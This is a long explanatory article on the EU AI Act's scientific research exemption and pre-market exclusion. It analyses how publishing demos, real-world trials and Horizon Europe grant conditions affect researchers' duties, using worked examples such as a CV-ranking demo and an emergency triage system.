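# The scientific research exemption in the EU AI Act and its effects on research policy

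## What the exemption says and how it differs from the exclusion for work before release

Under the scientific research exemption in Article 2(6), the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) does not apply to AI built and used only for scientific research. The pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system is released or put into use. The two are easy to confuse, and when a project's duties begin depends on which one it relies on.

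### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Act's rules for AI systems depend on risk, while its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, depend on what the models can do. A system combines a model, which is the trained component, with other parts, such as a user interface, so that someone can use it.

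The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and certain ways of exploiting people's vulnerabilities. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties. They include AI in medical devices and other regulated products, and AI for listed sensitive uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and border control. Some other systems, such as those that generate content, carry only transparency duties, and the Act leaves the rest unregulated. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, explain to machine-learning researchers that a high-risk system requires risk management throughout its life, rules for handling data, technical documentation, and measures for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking these rules and €35 million for a banned practice, and universities can be fined too.

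Most duties fall on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model and releases it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. Both definitions include public bodies as well as companies, so a university can be a provider, a deployer or both.

A provider's duties normally start with one of two events. Placing on the market is the first supply of a system or a general-purpose model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service is the supply of a system for first use, to a deployer or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. A hospital that starts diagnosing patients with a tool its own engineers wrote has put that tool into service, even if it never sold or published it.

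Not all of this applies yet. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Many of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

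The same amendment changed only paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13, leaving Articles 2(6) and 2(8) as they were. Both provisions in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), match the older version in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* word for word, so commentary from before the amendment still deals with the current wording.

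### The words of Article 2(6)

Under Article 2(6), the Act "does not apply" to AI systems or AI models, "including their output", that are "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". Both the development and the putting into service must have that sole purpose. Of the terms in this condition, the Act defines only "putting into service".

"Specifically developed" concerns how the AI came about. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, takes it to mean AI made to order for research, which rules out a general product that happens to be useful in a laboratory. That is the natural reading, but it fits badly with how many scientists now work. A biology group may take a commercial language model that was not developed specifically for science and build a system around it solely for literature mining. Pistillo suggests that such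 a system could be exempt even though the model inside it is not, because the Act says "AI systems or AI models". The "or" is weak evidence for this, since what looks like a late draft of the law, in Algolia's *Article 2*, has "AI systems and models" at this point. The change may owe more to final edits to the wording than to any decision about mixed cases.

Recital 109, one of the numbered paragraphs in the Act's preamble, exempts people who "develop or use" general-purpose models for scientific research from the duties that apply to those models, but Article 2(6) requires both development and use to be for research. Wernick and Meding take the recital to suggest that general-purpose models have a separate exception. Pistillo replies that recitals help to interpret the articles but cannot override them, and cites a line of EU court judgments in support.

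The phrase "put into service" in Article 2(6) means that the exemption covers AI in actual use, but the article does not mention placing on the market. Wernick and Meding conclude that the exemption protects only in-house research use and direct supply to a research partner, so publishing a system can end the protection. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, treat a system placed on the market solely for research as exempt too. The text favours Wernick and Meding's reading, since Article 2(8) mentions both placing on the market and putting into service. However, the drafting is imperfect, because the Act defines putting into service only for systems, while Article 2(6) applies the phrase to models as well.

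The words "sole purpose" are the strictest part of the exemption. On Pistillo's reading, AI that serves several purposes does not qualify, even if research is the main one. Meszaros and colleagues add that a sole purpose is hard to prove, since aims change over time and original intent is hard to establish. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider describes in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. If authorities interpreted "sole purpose" in the same way, a group's own documents would largely determine whether its AI qualified, but nothing in the Act links the two terms.

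The words "including their output" are easier to understand alongside another rule in Article 2, under which the Act can apply to a provider or deployer outside the EU merely because someone in the EU uses the system's output. Article 2(6) prevents this for research AI, so a European laboratory can use the predictions of an exempt American system without making the Act apply to the system's makers. But if a doctor uses those predictions to treat a patient, the system no longer serves research alone and fails the "sole purpose" condition.

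### The exclusion for work before release

While Article 2(6) applies to a kind of AI, Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion applies whatever the purpose of the work, so a company building a hiring tool for sale benefits as much as a university does while the tool is in development. Other EU law still applies during that time, and the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

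A scientific project may need both provisions in turn. Suppose a university team trains a system that scores exam essays, in order to study bias in marking. Article 2(8) covers the training. When the team starts using the finished system in its study, it puts the system into service and needs Article 2(6) from then on. A company that develops a hiring tool cannot rely on either provision once it puts the tool into service.

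Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) is hardly an exception, because the Act's duties begin with release or first use anyway. On that view, Article 2(8) mostly confirms when the Act starts to apply, and only Article 2(6) narrows the Act's scope. Article 2(8) also gives companies less freedom than it appears to. Anyone who plans to release a high-risk system must be able to show on the day of release how they chose and handled their data, so in practice they have to prepare for compliance during development, as Wernick and Meding note.

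Specialists sometimes confuse the two provisions. For example, *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) describes Article 2(8) as excluding AI developed solely for research and development, but that condition is in Article 2(6).

The provisions overlap partly because they have different origins. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no research exemption, which legal scholars criticised. Article 2(6) originated in the position that the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, adopted on 6 December 2022. That position also excluded all research and development activity on AI. The European Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 had a narrower exclusion, which ended at release or first use and did not cover real-world testing. Article 2(8) follows Parliament's version closely. According to European Sources Online's chronology, the negotiators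 reached a deal on 9 December 2023. They kept a provision from each side.

### What recital 25 adds

Recital 25 gives the reasons for both provisions. It begins by stating that the Act should respect the freedom of science and "should not undermine research and development activity" (quoted from the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law). Researchers can use that opening to argue for a generous reading of the exemption, but the rest of the recital is less helpful to them.

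Recital 25 treats "product-oriented research" separately, saying that the Act does not apply to it until release or first use. Pistillo infers that the "scientific research" of Article 2(6) must be research that is not product-oriented. Kostov (2026) finds the same division in the words "sole purpose", and remarks that this can make even a full exclusion of science from a law look insufficient. Pistillo's inference is plausible but not certain, because the recital defines neither kind of research and mentions product-oriented research only when discussing the period before release.

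The recital adds that "any other AI system" that may be used for research and development should remain subject to the Act. A sociologist who uses a commercial chatbot to sort interviews is not exempt just because the work is scientific, and neither is a psychologist who buys an emotion recognition tool. Their duties depend on the system's risk category. The sociologist will have few or none, while the buyer of a high-risk system takes on the duties of a deployer. Under the recital, all research, exempt or not, should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but a recital is not binding by itself.

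### Four combinations of development and use

Article 2(6) sets one condition on a system's development and another on its use, so a system can meet both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The table gives Meszaros and colleagues' conclusion for each case, with a medical example.

| Purpose of development | Purpose in use | Exempt? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only scientific research | Only scientific research | Yes | A university builds a system to analyse cancer images and runs it in its laboratory, never for diagnosis |
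| Only scientific research | Not only scientific research | No | The same university lets radiologists diagnose patients with that system |
| Not only scientific research | Only scientific research | Unclear | Developers begin a melanoma detector for hospital patients, change their minds midway and finish it as a research tool |
| Not only scientific research | Not only scientific research | No | A hospital's research unit builds a system for diagnosing lung cancer and brings it into routine care |

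The melanoma detector is a hard case because exempting it fits the exemption's purpose but not its literal wording. The words "specifically developed and put into service" require a research purpose at both stages, and the team had a clinical product in mind for part of the development. But the finished detector does nothing that an exempt one would not do, and no patient's treatment depends on it. Meszaros and colleagues say that refusing the exemption here "would not be logical". They attribute the doubt to the Act leaving open whether research must be the sole purpose throughout the research process.

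They are firmer about a case that looks similar, in which a company develops a lung cancer system for diagnosis and a university buys it and uses it purely for research. That system is not exempt, they write, because the company did not develop it solely for science. This fits recital 25, since a purchased diagnostic product is plainly one of the "other" systems that stay under the Act. It also means that the "unclear" row of the table is narrower than it seems and concerns projects that change direction before they are finished. One can argue that the melanoma team started development afresh when it changed its plan, and so developed the finished system specifically for research. The argument is good if the team redesigned the system around a scientific question, but weak if it only relabelled a nearly finished product.

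### What counts as scientific research

All of this depends on being able to tell scientific research from other research, but the Act does not define scientific research. EU data and copyright laws do not clearly define it either, although Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more* traces their special treatment of it back to a 1992 directive on rental and lending rights. EU copyright law does define a "research organisation", which Quintais (2025) discusses in *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters*. However, that definition concerns institutions, while Article 2(6) depends on the purpose of the AI.

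The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, could fill the gap. Under its recital 159, scientific research should be interpreted broadly to include applied research, privately funded research, and technological development and demonstration. Pistillo credits the parallel to the legal scholar Michèle Finck, who published the editorial *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* in the journal GRUR International in 2025. Wernick and Meding cite the same editorial for the view that the exemption is precarious, and repeat her call for the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation.

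There is a case for borrowing the GDPR's concept of scientific research. A group that trains AI on personal data works under both laws, and it would be odd for one project to count as science under the GDPR but not under the AI Act. CIPL (2026), a centre for information policy, defends the breadth of the GDPR's concept and adds that Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, uses an equally broad one.

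But the GDPR exempts researchers from much less than the AI Act does. It relaxes certain rules for them and requires safeguards in return, such as anonymisation and proportionality assessments, which Bizzaro and Napolitano consider a heavy burden in practice. Article 2(6) exempts research from the entire AI Act and sets no safeguards of its own, so a broad definition of research gives up more protection there. The wording is an even bigger obstacle to borrowing the GDPR's definition. Recital 159's "technological development and demonstration" sounds very much like the product-oriented research that the AI Act's recital 25 treats separately, and anyone who adopts recital 159 in full has to explain away that distinction.

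The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 offers a closer match. Its recital 25 counts research as scientific whatever the institution's structure or funding, but excludes research by companies that aims to develop or improve products or services. Applied to the AI Act, that definition would cover basic science in a corporate laboratory but not the same company's work on its next release. Meszaros and colleagues take a similar view of institutions. They think a body's public or private status may be an indication, but the deciding factor is whether the activity is exclusively scientific. The definition is less helpful for a university's applied research, where a partner company may have a product in mind even if the scientists do not. Pistillo looks instead to EU chemicals law, which does define scientific research and development and distinguishes it from product-oriented research and development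 by scale as well as purpose.

A definition of "scientific research" may still come from outside the AI Act. The Commission proposed one on 19 November 2025 as part of changes to data protection law, as Tampere University notes in its comments on draft data protection guidelines. The proposed definition expressly allows for commercial research and requires adherence to ethical standards. Members of the European Parliament tabled 22 amendments and disagreed, among other things, about whether the definition should include development. A definition in the GDPR would not automatically carry over to Article 2(6), but according to the Wolters Kluwer article, it is likely to guide courts when they interpret other EU law.

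## Where research projects lose the exemption and what researchers ask for

A research team can meet both conditions of Article 2(6) for years and then lose the exemption by releasing software alongside an article. The article alone does not cause this problem, because it is not an AI system. Wernick and Meding describe the problem in the version of their paper that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

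### The publication problem

The argument relies on the Act's wording. The scientific research exemption does not mention placing on the market, and even free supply can count as placing on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. Wernick and Meding add that offering a system for download or cloud use can be enough to count, citing the Commission's handbook on EU product rules (the Blue Guide).

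Machine-learning researchers routinely post code and trained models on sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and major conferences encourage it. If such an upload places a system on the market, the scientific research exemption does not cover it, and the pre-market exclusion ends. The team is then a provider, with the same duties as a company that sells a similar product. A company that intends to comply at launch can run into the same problem by publishing an early research version. The AI Act also matters to authors outside the EU, because ICML's ethics rules require compliance with it.

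Wernick and Meding suggest that publishing is not part of research, because the Oxford English Dictionary defines research as systematic investigation aimed at contributing to knowledge, and nobody needs to upload anything to investigate. This is the weakest part of their case. A dictionary carries little weight in interpreting an EU law, and a machine-learning result that nobody else can run contributes less to knowledge. But their argument doesn't need this step, because Article 2(6) does not mention placing on the market for any purpose. It fails only on the broader reading by Meszaros and colleagues, in which the exemption includes systems placed on the market solely for research.

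### A demo that ranks job applicants

Suppose a university lab trains a model on old CVs to study whether AI treats job applicants with foreign names unfairly. To accompany the paper, the lab puts a demo on Hugging Face, where anyone can paste in a job advertisement and several CVs and get a ranking of the applicants.

The pre-market exclusion applied while the lab trained the model, and the scientific research exemption applied while it ran the study. The demo adds a web page, which turns the model into an AI system that outsiders can use to decide whom to interview. The Commission's overview of the AI Act gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. If the upload counts as placing the system on the market, the university becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system.

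The university would then need a risk management system, planned in advance and maintained for as long as the demo exists, even after the paper comes out. The rules on data governance would require it to document its design choices, its handling of personal data and its measures against bias. It would also have to plan for backups and failures, protect the demo against attack, and keep all the documentation up to date. If it failed to meet these requirements, it could be fined up to €15 million.

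These duties start for the lab in December 2027, but most of the technical standards meant to help providers meet them do not exist yet. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service. Few labs have the money or staff to comply, so most would probably take the demo offline.

Wernick and Meding concede that research organisations are an unlikely target for enforcement. They expect the harm to come from university legal departments advising against publication whenever the law is unclear. By analogy with the GDPR, whose difficulties for medical research emerged only gradually, they estimate a more than 50% probability that the Act will influence research. There is no case law yet to test that estimate.

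### Commercial activity, finished products and the freedom of science

The argument depends on an academic upload being a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, that is judged case by case, based on how regularly someone supplies a product, the characteristics of the product and the supplier, and the supplier's intentions. Non-profit organisations can engage in commercial activity, but occasional supply by charities or hobbyists does not count. A lab that posts one demo with one paper looks closer to a hobbyist than to a software company.

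Wernick and Meding prefer a broad reading, in which "commercial" includes professional activity in general. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, that public authorities can be providers, and that many high-risk uses are in government. They argue that the Act would lose its purpose if "commercial" left out public bodies. But the Act would still apply to governments on a narrow reading. A public authority that builds a system for its own use, or supplies one directly to another authority, puts the system into service, and the definition of putting into service does not require a commercial activity. For a university acting alone, the case for the narrow reading seems stronger than Wernick and Meding allow, but it is much weaker if a partner company hopes to sell the result.

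The lab could also be treated as having put the system into service, even without placing it on the market, if a recruiter starts using the demo and so becomes a deployer. The definition requires supply for first use "directly to the deployer", and it is unclear whether a public web page meets that requirement.

Another reply is that the AI Act is partly product safety law, which deals with finished products, while research produces prototypes. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act goes beyond product safety, and that it may be impossible to say when an AI system is finished, because the legal definition allows for systems that keep adapting after deployment. Their second point is weak, since many systems do not change after release. Still, the prototype argument is stronger for half-working code than for the hiring demo, which any visitor can use much like a commercial tool.

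Another argument is that the Act does not regulate academic publishing because it does not mention it, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science. Wernick and Meding respond that the legislators protected science by writing exemptions, and that those exemptions do not account for how AI researchers publish. This response slightly understates the Charter's role, because EU courts interpret legislation in line with the Charter where the wording allows. The freedom of science could therefore decide how a court reads an unclear term such as "commercial activity", but it could hardly create a whole exemption for publishing when the legislators did not write one.

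### Open licences, bare models and research-only labels

An open-source licence does not exempt the hiring demo. Article 2(12), in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans or carry transparency duties. This makes sense, because a recruiter can reject people unfairly with a free tool as easily as with an expensive one. For general-purpose models, an open licence removes only some of the provider's duties, and none if the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

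Releasing only the model is more promising. The high-risk duties apply to systems, and the definition of placing on the market covers only systems and general-purpose models. If the lab posted its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without the web page, it would arguably release nothing that the high-risk rules cover. Anyone who built a hiring tool from those weights would be the provider of that tool. However, the line between a model and a system is unclear, and Wernick and Meding warn that uploading a model to certain repositories could turn it into a system. This might happen, for example, if the site lets visitors run the model in their browser. The approach also does not work for general-purpose models, which have their own duties.

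A research-only label relies on intended purpose, because the use a provider states for a system determines whether it is high-risk. If someone else later turns a research system into a hiring tool, responsibility can pass to them. Wernick and Meding suggest labelling such releases "pre-compliant research publications". But providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Wernick and Meding accept that a label fails where the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights are obvious. A label on the hiring demo would not be very credible while the page invites visitors to paste in real CVs. It would be more credible if the demo accepted only invented CVs from the study.

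Under the Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model whose licence limits it to research does not qualify as open source, so its provider loses the regulatory relief that an open licence brings. The guidelines seem to allow narrower restrictions for safety reasons. It is uncertain how far any disclaimer or licence would protect a researcher from liability.

### Trials, bought tools and banned systems

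A project can also come under the Act without publishing anything. This happens most often in trials with real users or patients, because the pre-market exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under Articles 57 to 61, researchers with a high-risk system can run the trial themselves, which requires a testing plan, prior approval from the authorities, the participants' informed consent, oversight and a time limit. They can instead join a regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme that a national authority sets up for developing and testing AI. Each member state should have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027.

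The Act does not define "real-world conditions", so it is not always clear when a trial has begun. Meszaros and colleagues discuss a system that runs silently in a hospital, sending live patient data to a laboratory but showing the doctors nothing, so no patient's treatment changes. But if the system is meant for diagnosis, the team may well be testing it for that purpose outside the laboratory, and would then need approval and consent. If the team is only checking the hardware or the data transfer, the work may still count as development.

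The Act still applies to tools bought for research, such as the commercial lung cancer system that a university buys for a study. A buyer that substantially changes a high-risk system can become responsible for it as a provider. A lab that retrains a bought tool might argue that it has developed a new system solely for research, but the Act does not specify how much retraining that would take.

Research on banned systems is riskier, because the Act forbids using them as well as releasing them. Wernick and Meding mention a 2021 paper in which Michal Kosinski found that facial recognition can reveal people's political orientation. The Act now bans biometric systems that sort people by certain protected characteristics. A team that builds its own system for such a study can invoke Article 2(6), though Wernick and Meding expect a narrow reading because the legislators put protection ahead of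 innovation in the bans. A team that examines someone else's banned system cannot show that the system was developed for research, so the team may be liable as a deployer, even if it aims to make AI safer.

The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, raises the same difficulty. It concerns AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that the ban should not stop providers from developing image-generation capabilities. For deployers, the recitals describe the prohibited conduct as using a system for the purpose of generating such material, including by circumventing its safeguards. Read literally, that could include a researcher who tests a released image generator's safeguards by trying to break them.

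### What researchers and industry ask for

Researchers were lobbying before the Act had a research exemption. According to Wernick and Meding, Smuha and colleagues criticised the Commission's draft in 2021 for lacking one. In December 2021 The Guild, an association of research-intensive universities, urged the negotiators to consider universities' perspectives, which groups with vested interests might otherwise overshadow. It warned that the law could harm research much as EU data law had, according to Research Professional News' *Views of research actors on artificial intelligence must not be overlooked*. The final Act contained exemptions for research, and the argument since then has been about their scope.

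In mid-2024 the European drug makers' federation, EFPIA, expected companies that use AI to discover and develop drugs to be exempt, as Citeline's *AI Used In Drug R&D Likely Exempt From Tough EU AI Rules* reported. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, EFPIA also believes that the high-risk rules would not apply to most AI in medicines research even without an exemption, partly because the product laws listed in the Act do not cover the software. If that is right, Article 2(6) matters little to drug companies. It matters more to makers of medical devices. Most higher-risk devices that contain AI automatically count as high-risk AI systems, according to Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge*.

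The Digital Omnibus gave interested groups another chance to ask for changes. In April 2026 the European Alliance for Research Excellence (EARE), which also campaigns for researchers' freedom to mine text and data, published a position paper on the simplification package. EARE wants clearer wording so that joint public-private AI research does not face a provider's full duties too early. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asks for clear exemptions that include real-world testing before release. The legislators granted neither request. EARE's could fit within the current approach, but the industry request would reverse the last sentence of Article 2(8) and remove the Act's safeguards for people who take part in trials.

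Legal scholars mostly want certainty. Wernick and Meding want a revision or official interpretation of the Act to explain how models differ from systems, when academic publishing triggers duties, whether research-only licences and disclaimers are valid, and how the exemptions apply to banned, high-risk and general-purpose AI. They also want researchers who have to comply to get the same concessions as small companies and start-ups. They accept that some AI may be too dangerous to release, even for science, and do not want complete freedom to publish. However, they object that the Act would control such releases with rules written for manufacturers, and would prefer safeguards that fit the research process. They also do not want companies to use the exemptions to avoid a provider's duties.

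Meszaros and colleagues worry more about that kind of avoidance. They propose clearer definitions of scientific research and real-world conditions, and a procedure for deciding when a system has moved from research into real use. They also suggest transparency requirements for research projects with private partners. These would matter for many publicly funded projects, since funders often require both private partners and the sharing of results. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, also has a section on the research exemptions.

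Guidance would be quicker than an amendment but could do less. The Commission could state that a university's occasional upload is not normally a commercial activity, which would remove much of the publication problem in practice. Guidance could not exempt real-world testing, because Article 2(8) expressly rules that out. The courts could also still disagree with the Commission's interpretation.

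### The promised guidance

In a document on the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission wrote that consultations had shown a need for guidance on how the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) work in practice, and that it would work on this "with priority". It repeated the promise on 4 December 2025 in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. That statement lists eleven sets of guidelines for 2026, on subjects such as high-risk classification and the reporting of serious incidents. It mentions guidance on the research exemptions in a separate paragraph after the list and sets no separate deadline for it.

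Both texts single out preclinical research and product development for medicines and medical devices. Wernick and Meding noticed the same emphasis in the Omnibus proposal. The guidance may therefore cover device makers' questions about testing before computer scientists' questions about GitHub.

NSF's *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) records that the Commission began publishing draft guidance on various parts of the Act in May 2026, starting with the transparency duties. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft or final text on the research exemptions by early December 2026, a year after promising guidance on them. Mondaq reports that medical researchers have joint guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board, which discusses how the exemptions apply to clinical studies. There seems to be nothing comparable for a lab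 that wants to publish a demo with its paper.

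## What Horizon Europe and the Commission's research department require

A research project outside the AI Act can still have duties concerning its AI, because its funding contract may impose them. The largest funder at EU level is Horizon Europe, whose main work programme for 2026 and 2027 offers €14 billion, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025). That includes a €90 million call for trustworthy AI in science. Recipients sign a grant agreement whose rules on law and ethics make no exception for scientific research.

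### What the contract adds to the law

The European Commission's Horizon Europe Model Grant Agreement, or *HE MGA* (2026), is the standard contract. The organisations that receive the money (the beneficiaries) agree to obey all applicable EU, international and national law under Article 11, and to meet the highest ethical standards under Article 14. Neither article mentions the AI Act by name.

Article 11 of the grant agreement requires compliance with "applicable" law, which does not include the AI Act if Article 2(6) of the Act exempts the project's system. But a university that wrongly relies on the exemption may breach both the Act and its grant agreement.

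Article 14 applies whether or not the project is exempt. The detailed rules in Annex 5 require beneficiaries to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and pay particular attention to privacy, non-discrimination and people's physical and mental integrity. Beneficiaries must also obtain all required approvals, for example from an ethics committee or a data protection authority, before they start a task that raises ethical issues. The AI Act's high-risk rules protect many of the same interests, but in far more technical detail.

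Annex 5 also rules out funding for activities that all member states prohibit, so the EU probably cannot fund research on banned AI unless Article 2(6) exempts the research.

The European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025) is a funding manual that explains these clauses to beneficiaries. It cannot determine who is exempt from the AI Act.

### Declaring AI and passing ethics review

Every applicant fills in a table of ethics issues. The 2026 version (Slovak Academy of Sciences, *Ethics Issues table*, 2026) includes a question on whether the activity involves the "development, deployment and/or use" of AI. Applicants who answer yes must explain whether this could raise concerns about human rights and values, and how they will address them.

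The ethics self-assessment's question about AI covers tools the project buys as well as AI it builds. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) explains that this is because the way people deploy or use an AI system can change its ethical character. A sociologist who uses a commercial chatbot to sort interviews therefore gives the same answer as a lab that trains its own model, although only the lab could qualify for the scientific research exemption.

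*Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) explains that applicants write a self-assessment setting out the ethical and legal requirements for their research and how they will meet them. Ethics experts then screen the proposals that have done well in the scientific evaluation. If a proposal raises serious or complex issues, at least four external experts assess it in full. They can set requirements, ask for an independent ethics adviser, or order checks during the project. They can declare a proposal ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment.

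Fernandez-Ranada's main example for AI is discrimination. Applicants should explain how they will avoid bias, for example through counterfactual evaluation, which can mean changing a detail such as a person's sex in the data and checking whether the result changes. The experts' requirements become part of the grant agreement, according to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 15. General Annexes* (May 2026 version, which may be a draft amendment). An ethics panel can therefore require an exempt project to test for bias much as the AI Act would.

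In the self-assessment, applicants have to describe the legal requirements for their research, so a careful applicant has to decide whether the AI Act applies and put the answer in writing before the work starts. So far, they have to do this without the Commission's promised guidance on the exemptions.

The standard instructions help little with that decision. The self-assessment guide that Fernandez-Ranada cited in March 2026 dates from July 2021, three years before the Act became law. Some smaller schemes have newer material. Eureka's *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), for the Eurostars programme that Horizon Europe co-funds, added information on the AI Act in 2023 and 2025. The unofficial Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions blog's *PF* (2025) tells applicants for EU research fellowships to be aware of how the Act can affect their work.

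### Robustness, checks and sanctions

The Commission used to ask applicants to show that their AI was technically robust, which includes accuracy, reliability, reproducibility and resistance to attack. Since the 2025 work programme, applicants have had to do so only if the conditions of their funding topic require it, according to *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), the Commission's standard briefing for evaluators. The change was meant to simplify applications. Neither the AI Act nor the scientific evaluation now requires evidence of robustness from an exempt project on a topic without that condition, although an ethics panel could still ask for some.

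Once the project is running, the European Commission's model agreement allows the funder to check whether the beneficiaries are complying. The funder can order reviews and audits, bring in outside experts and visit the premises. The beneficiaries then have 30 days to comment on the findings. After a serious breach, including one of the ethics rules, the funder can terminate the grant or reduce it in proportion to the seriousness of the breach. It can suspend payments on suspicion alone, but must first give the beneficiary a chance to respond.

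If an organisation commits systemic or recurrent breaches in one grant, the funder can extend the consequences to its other EU grants. A university with dozens of grants may worry about this more than about the AI Act's fines, since Wernick and Meding think the Act is unlikely to be enforced against research organisations.

### Can a funded project have research as its sole purpose?

Horizon Europe beneficiaries must use their best efforts to exploit their results for up to four years after the project ends, either themselves or through someone else, for example by licensing. If nobody has exploited the results after a year, the beneficiaries must normally advertise them on the Horizon Results Platform, a site for finding interested parties. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with Article 2(6), which exempts AI only if scientific research is the sole purpose of both developing and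 using it.

The duty to exploit results conflicts with the research exemption less than it appears to, because the grant agreement counts further research outside the project as exploitation, as well as commercial products. A university can therefore meet the duty by using its AI system in a new study. The duty also applies to results in general, while Article 2(6) applies to a particular AI system. If a lab builds a system to search for signs of disease in blood samples, and a company later sells a blood test based on the findings, the lab has helped to exploit its results commercially even though the system has been used only for research.

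The exemption is harder to claim when beneficiaries plan to sell or license the AI itself. Applications normally include a plan for exploiting and disseminating the results, and if applicants expect the project to produce a product or service, the plan must include a strategy for it. A plan to license the model to a software company is evidence, written before the project starts, that research was not the developers' only purpose. An applicant that claims the exemption in the ethics section and promises a product in the exploitation plan contradicts itself.

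The type of grant also affects whether the exemption applies. The European Commission's General Annexes distinguish research and innovation actions, which aim primarily at new knowledge or at exploring whether a technology is feasible, from innovation actions, which aim directly at new or improved products, processes or services. AI developed in an innovation action will rarely meet the "sole purpose" condition, because such actions are very close to the "product-oriented research" in the Act's recital 25. AI developed in a research and innovation action is more likely to qualify, but it won't always, because these actions can also include exploring the feasibility of a new product.

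A project can still rely on the pre-market exclusion despite these requirements. A consortium with openly commercial plans needs the Article 2(6) exemption only if it starts using the finished system, but by then its exploitation plan may have ruled out that exemption.

The duty to share results openly creates a different problem, because publishing an AI system may count as placing it on the market. The agreement requires open access to peer-reviewed articles, and to research data unless there is a good reason to keep them closed. It does not generally require beneficiaries to upload their models, but they must provide information about the tools others would need to check an article's conclusions. Beneficiaries also have a broader duty to disseminate results, which allows restrictions to protect legitimate interests.

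However, applicants can create a stricter duty for themselves. Evaluators score a proposal's open science practices, including how it shares research outputs, and the grant agreement counts software and models as research outputs. That gives applicants a reason to promise a public release. If they win the grant and the promise is in the project description, Article 11 of the agreement obliges them to keep it. A lab that promised in 2026 to put a demo of a hiring tool online might find in 2028 that doing so would make it the provider of a high-risk system. The sensible course would be to ask for an amendment, since Article 11 also requires the lab to obey the law.

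### A triage system built by three partners

Suppose a university, a hospital and a small company share a grant to build an AI system that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need care. The university wants to study whether such systems underestimate the needs of older people, the hospital wants shorter waiting times, and the company wants to sell the system. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The table covers the system from training to sale.

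| Stage | Position under the AI Act | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| The university trains the system on old patient records | The pre-market exclusion applies | Settled |
| Researchers test it on other old records in the laboratory | The pre-market exclusion still applies | Settled |
| The system ranks patients as they arrive, but staff cannot see the results | This may be testing in real-world conditions | Open |
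| Nurses see the rankings during a trial and act on them | The pre-market exclusion does not apply, and the scientific research exemption probably does not either | First part settled, second part interpretation |
| The university posts the system online with an article | The Act applies if the upload counts as placing on the market | Disputed |
| The company sells the system under its own name | The company is the provider of a high-risk system | Settled |
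| The university goes on using its copy for research | The scientific research exemption probably does not apply | Interpretation |

The grant conditions apply from the first stage. The partners declare that the project uses AI, explain how they will prevent discrimination against older or disabled patients, and obtain the necessary approvals before they handle any patient records. Data protection law also applies to the records, whether or not the AI Act does.

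The trial with nurses is the first stage at which the AI Act clearly matters. The partners can no longer rely on the pre-market exclusion, because the trial counts as testing in real-world conditions. They could argue that it is still scientific research and so comes under Article 2(6), but that argument is weak because the hospital is using the system to decide who sees a doctor first and the company needs the trial for its product. If the system is also a medical device, the rules on clinical studies of devices apply too.

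The wording of the proposal may commit the partners to a real-world test early on. Some Horizon Europe topics specify a technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 to 9. Level 4 means that a technology works in a laboratory, while level 7 means that a prototype has been demonstrated in an operational environment. For a triage system, that environment would normally be an emergency department, so partners who promise level 7 have more or less promised a real-world test and should budget for the Act's safeguards.

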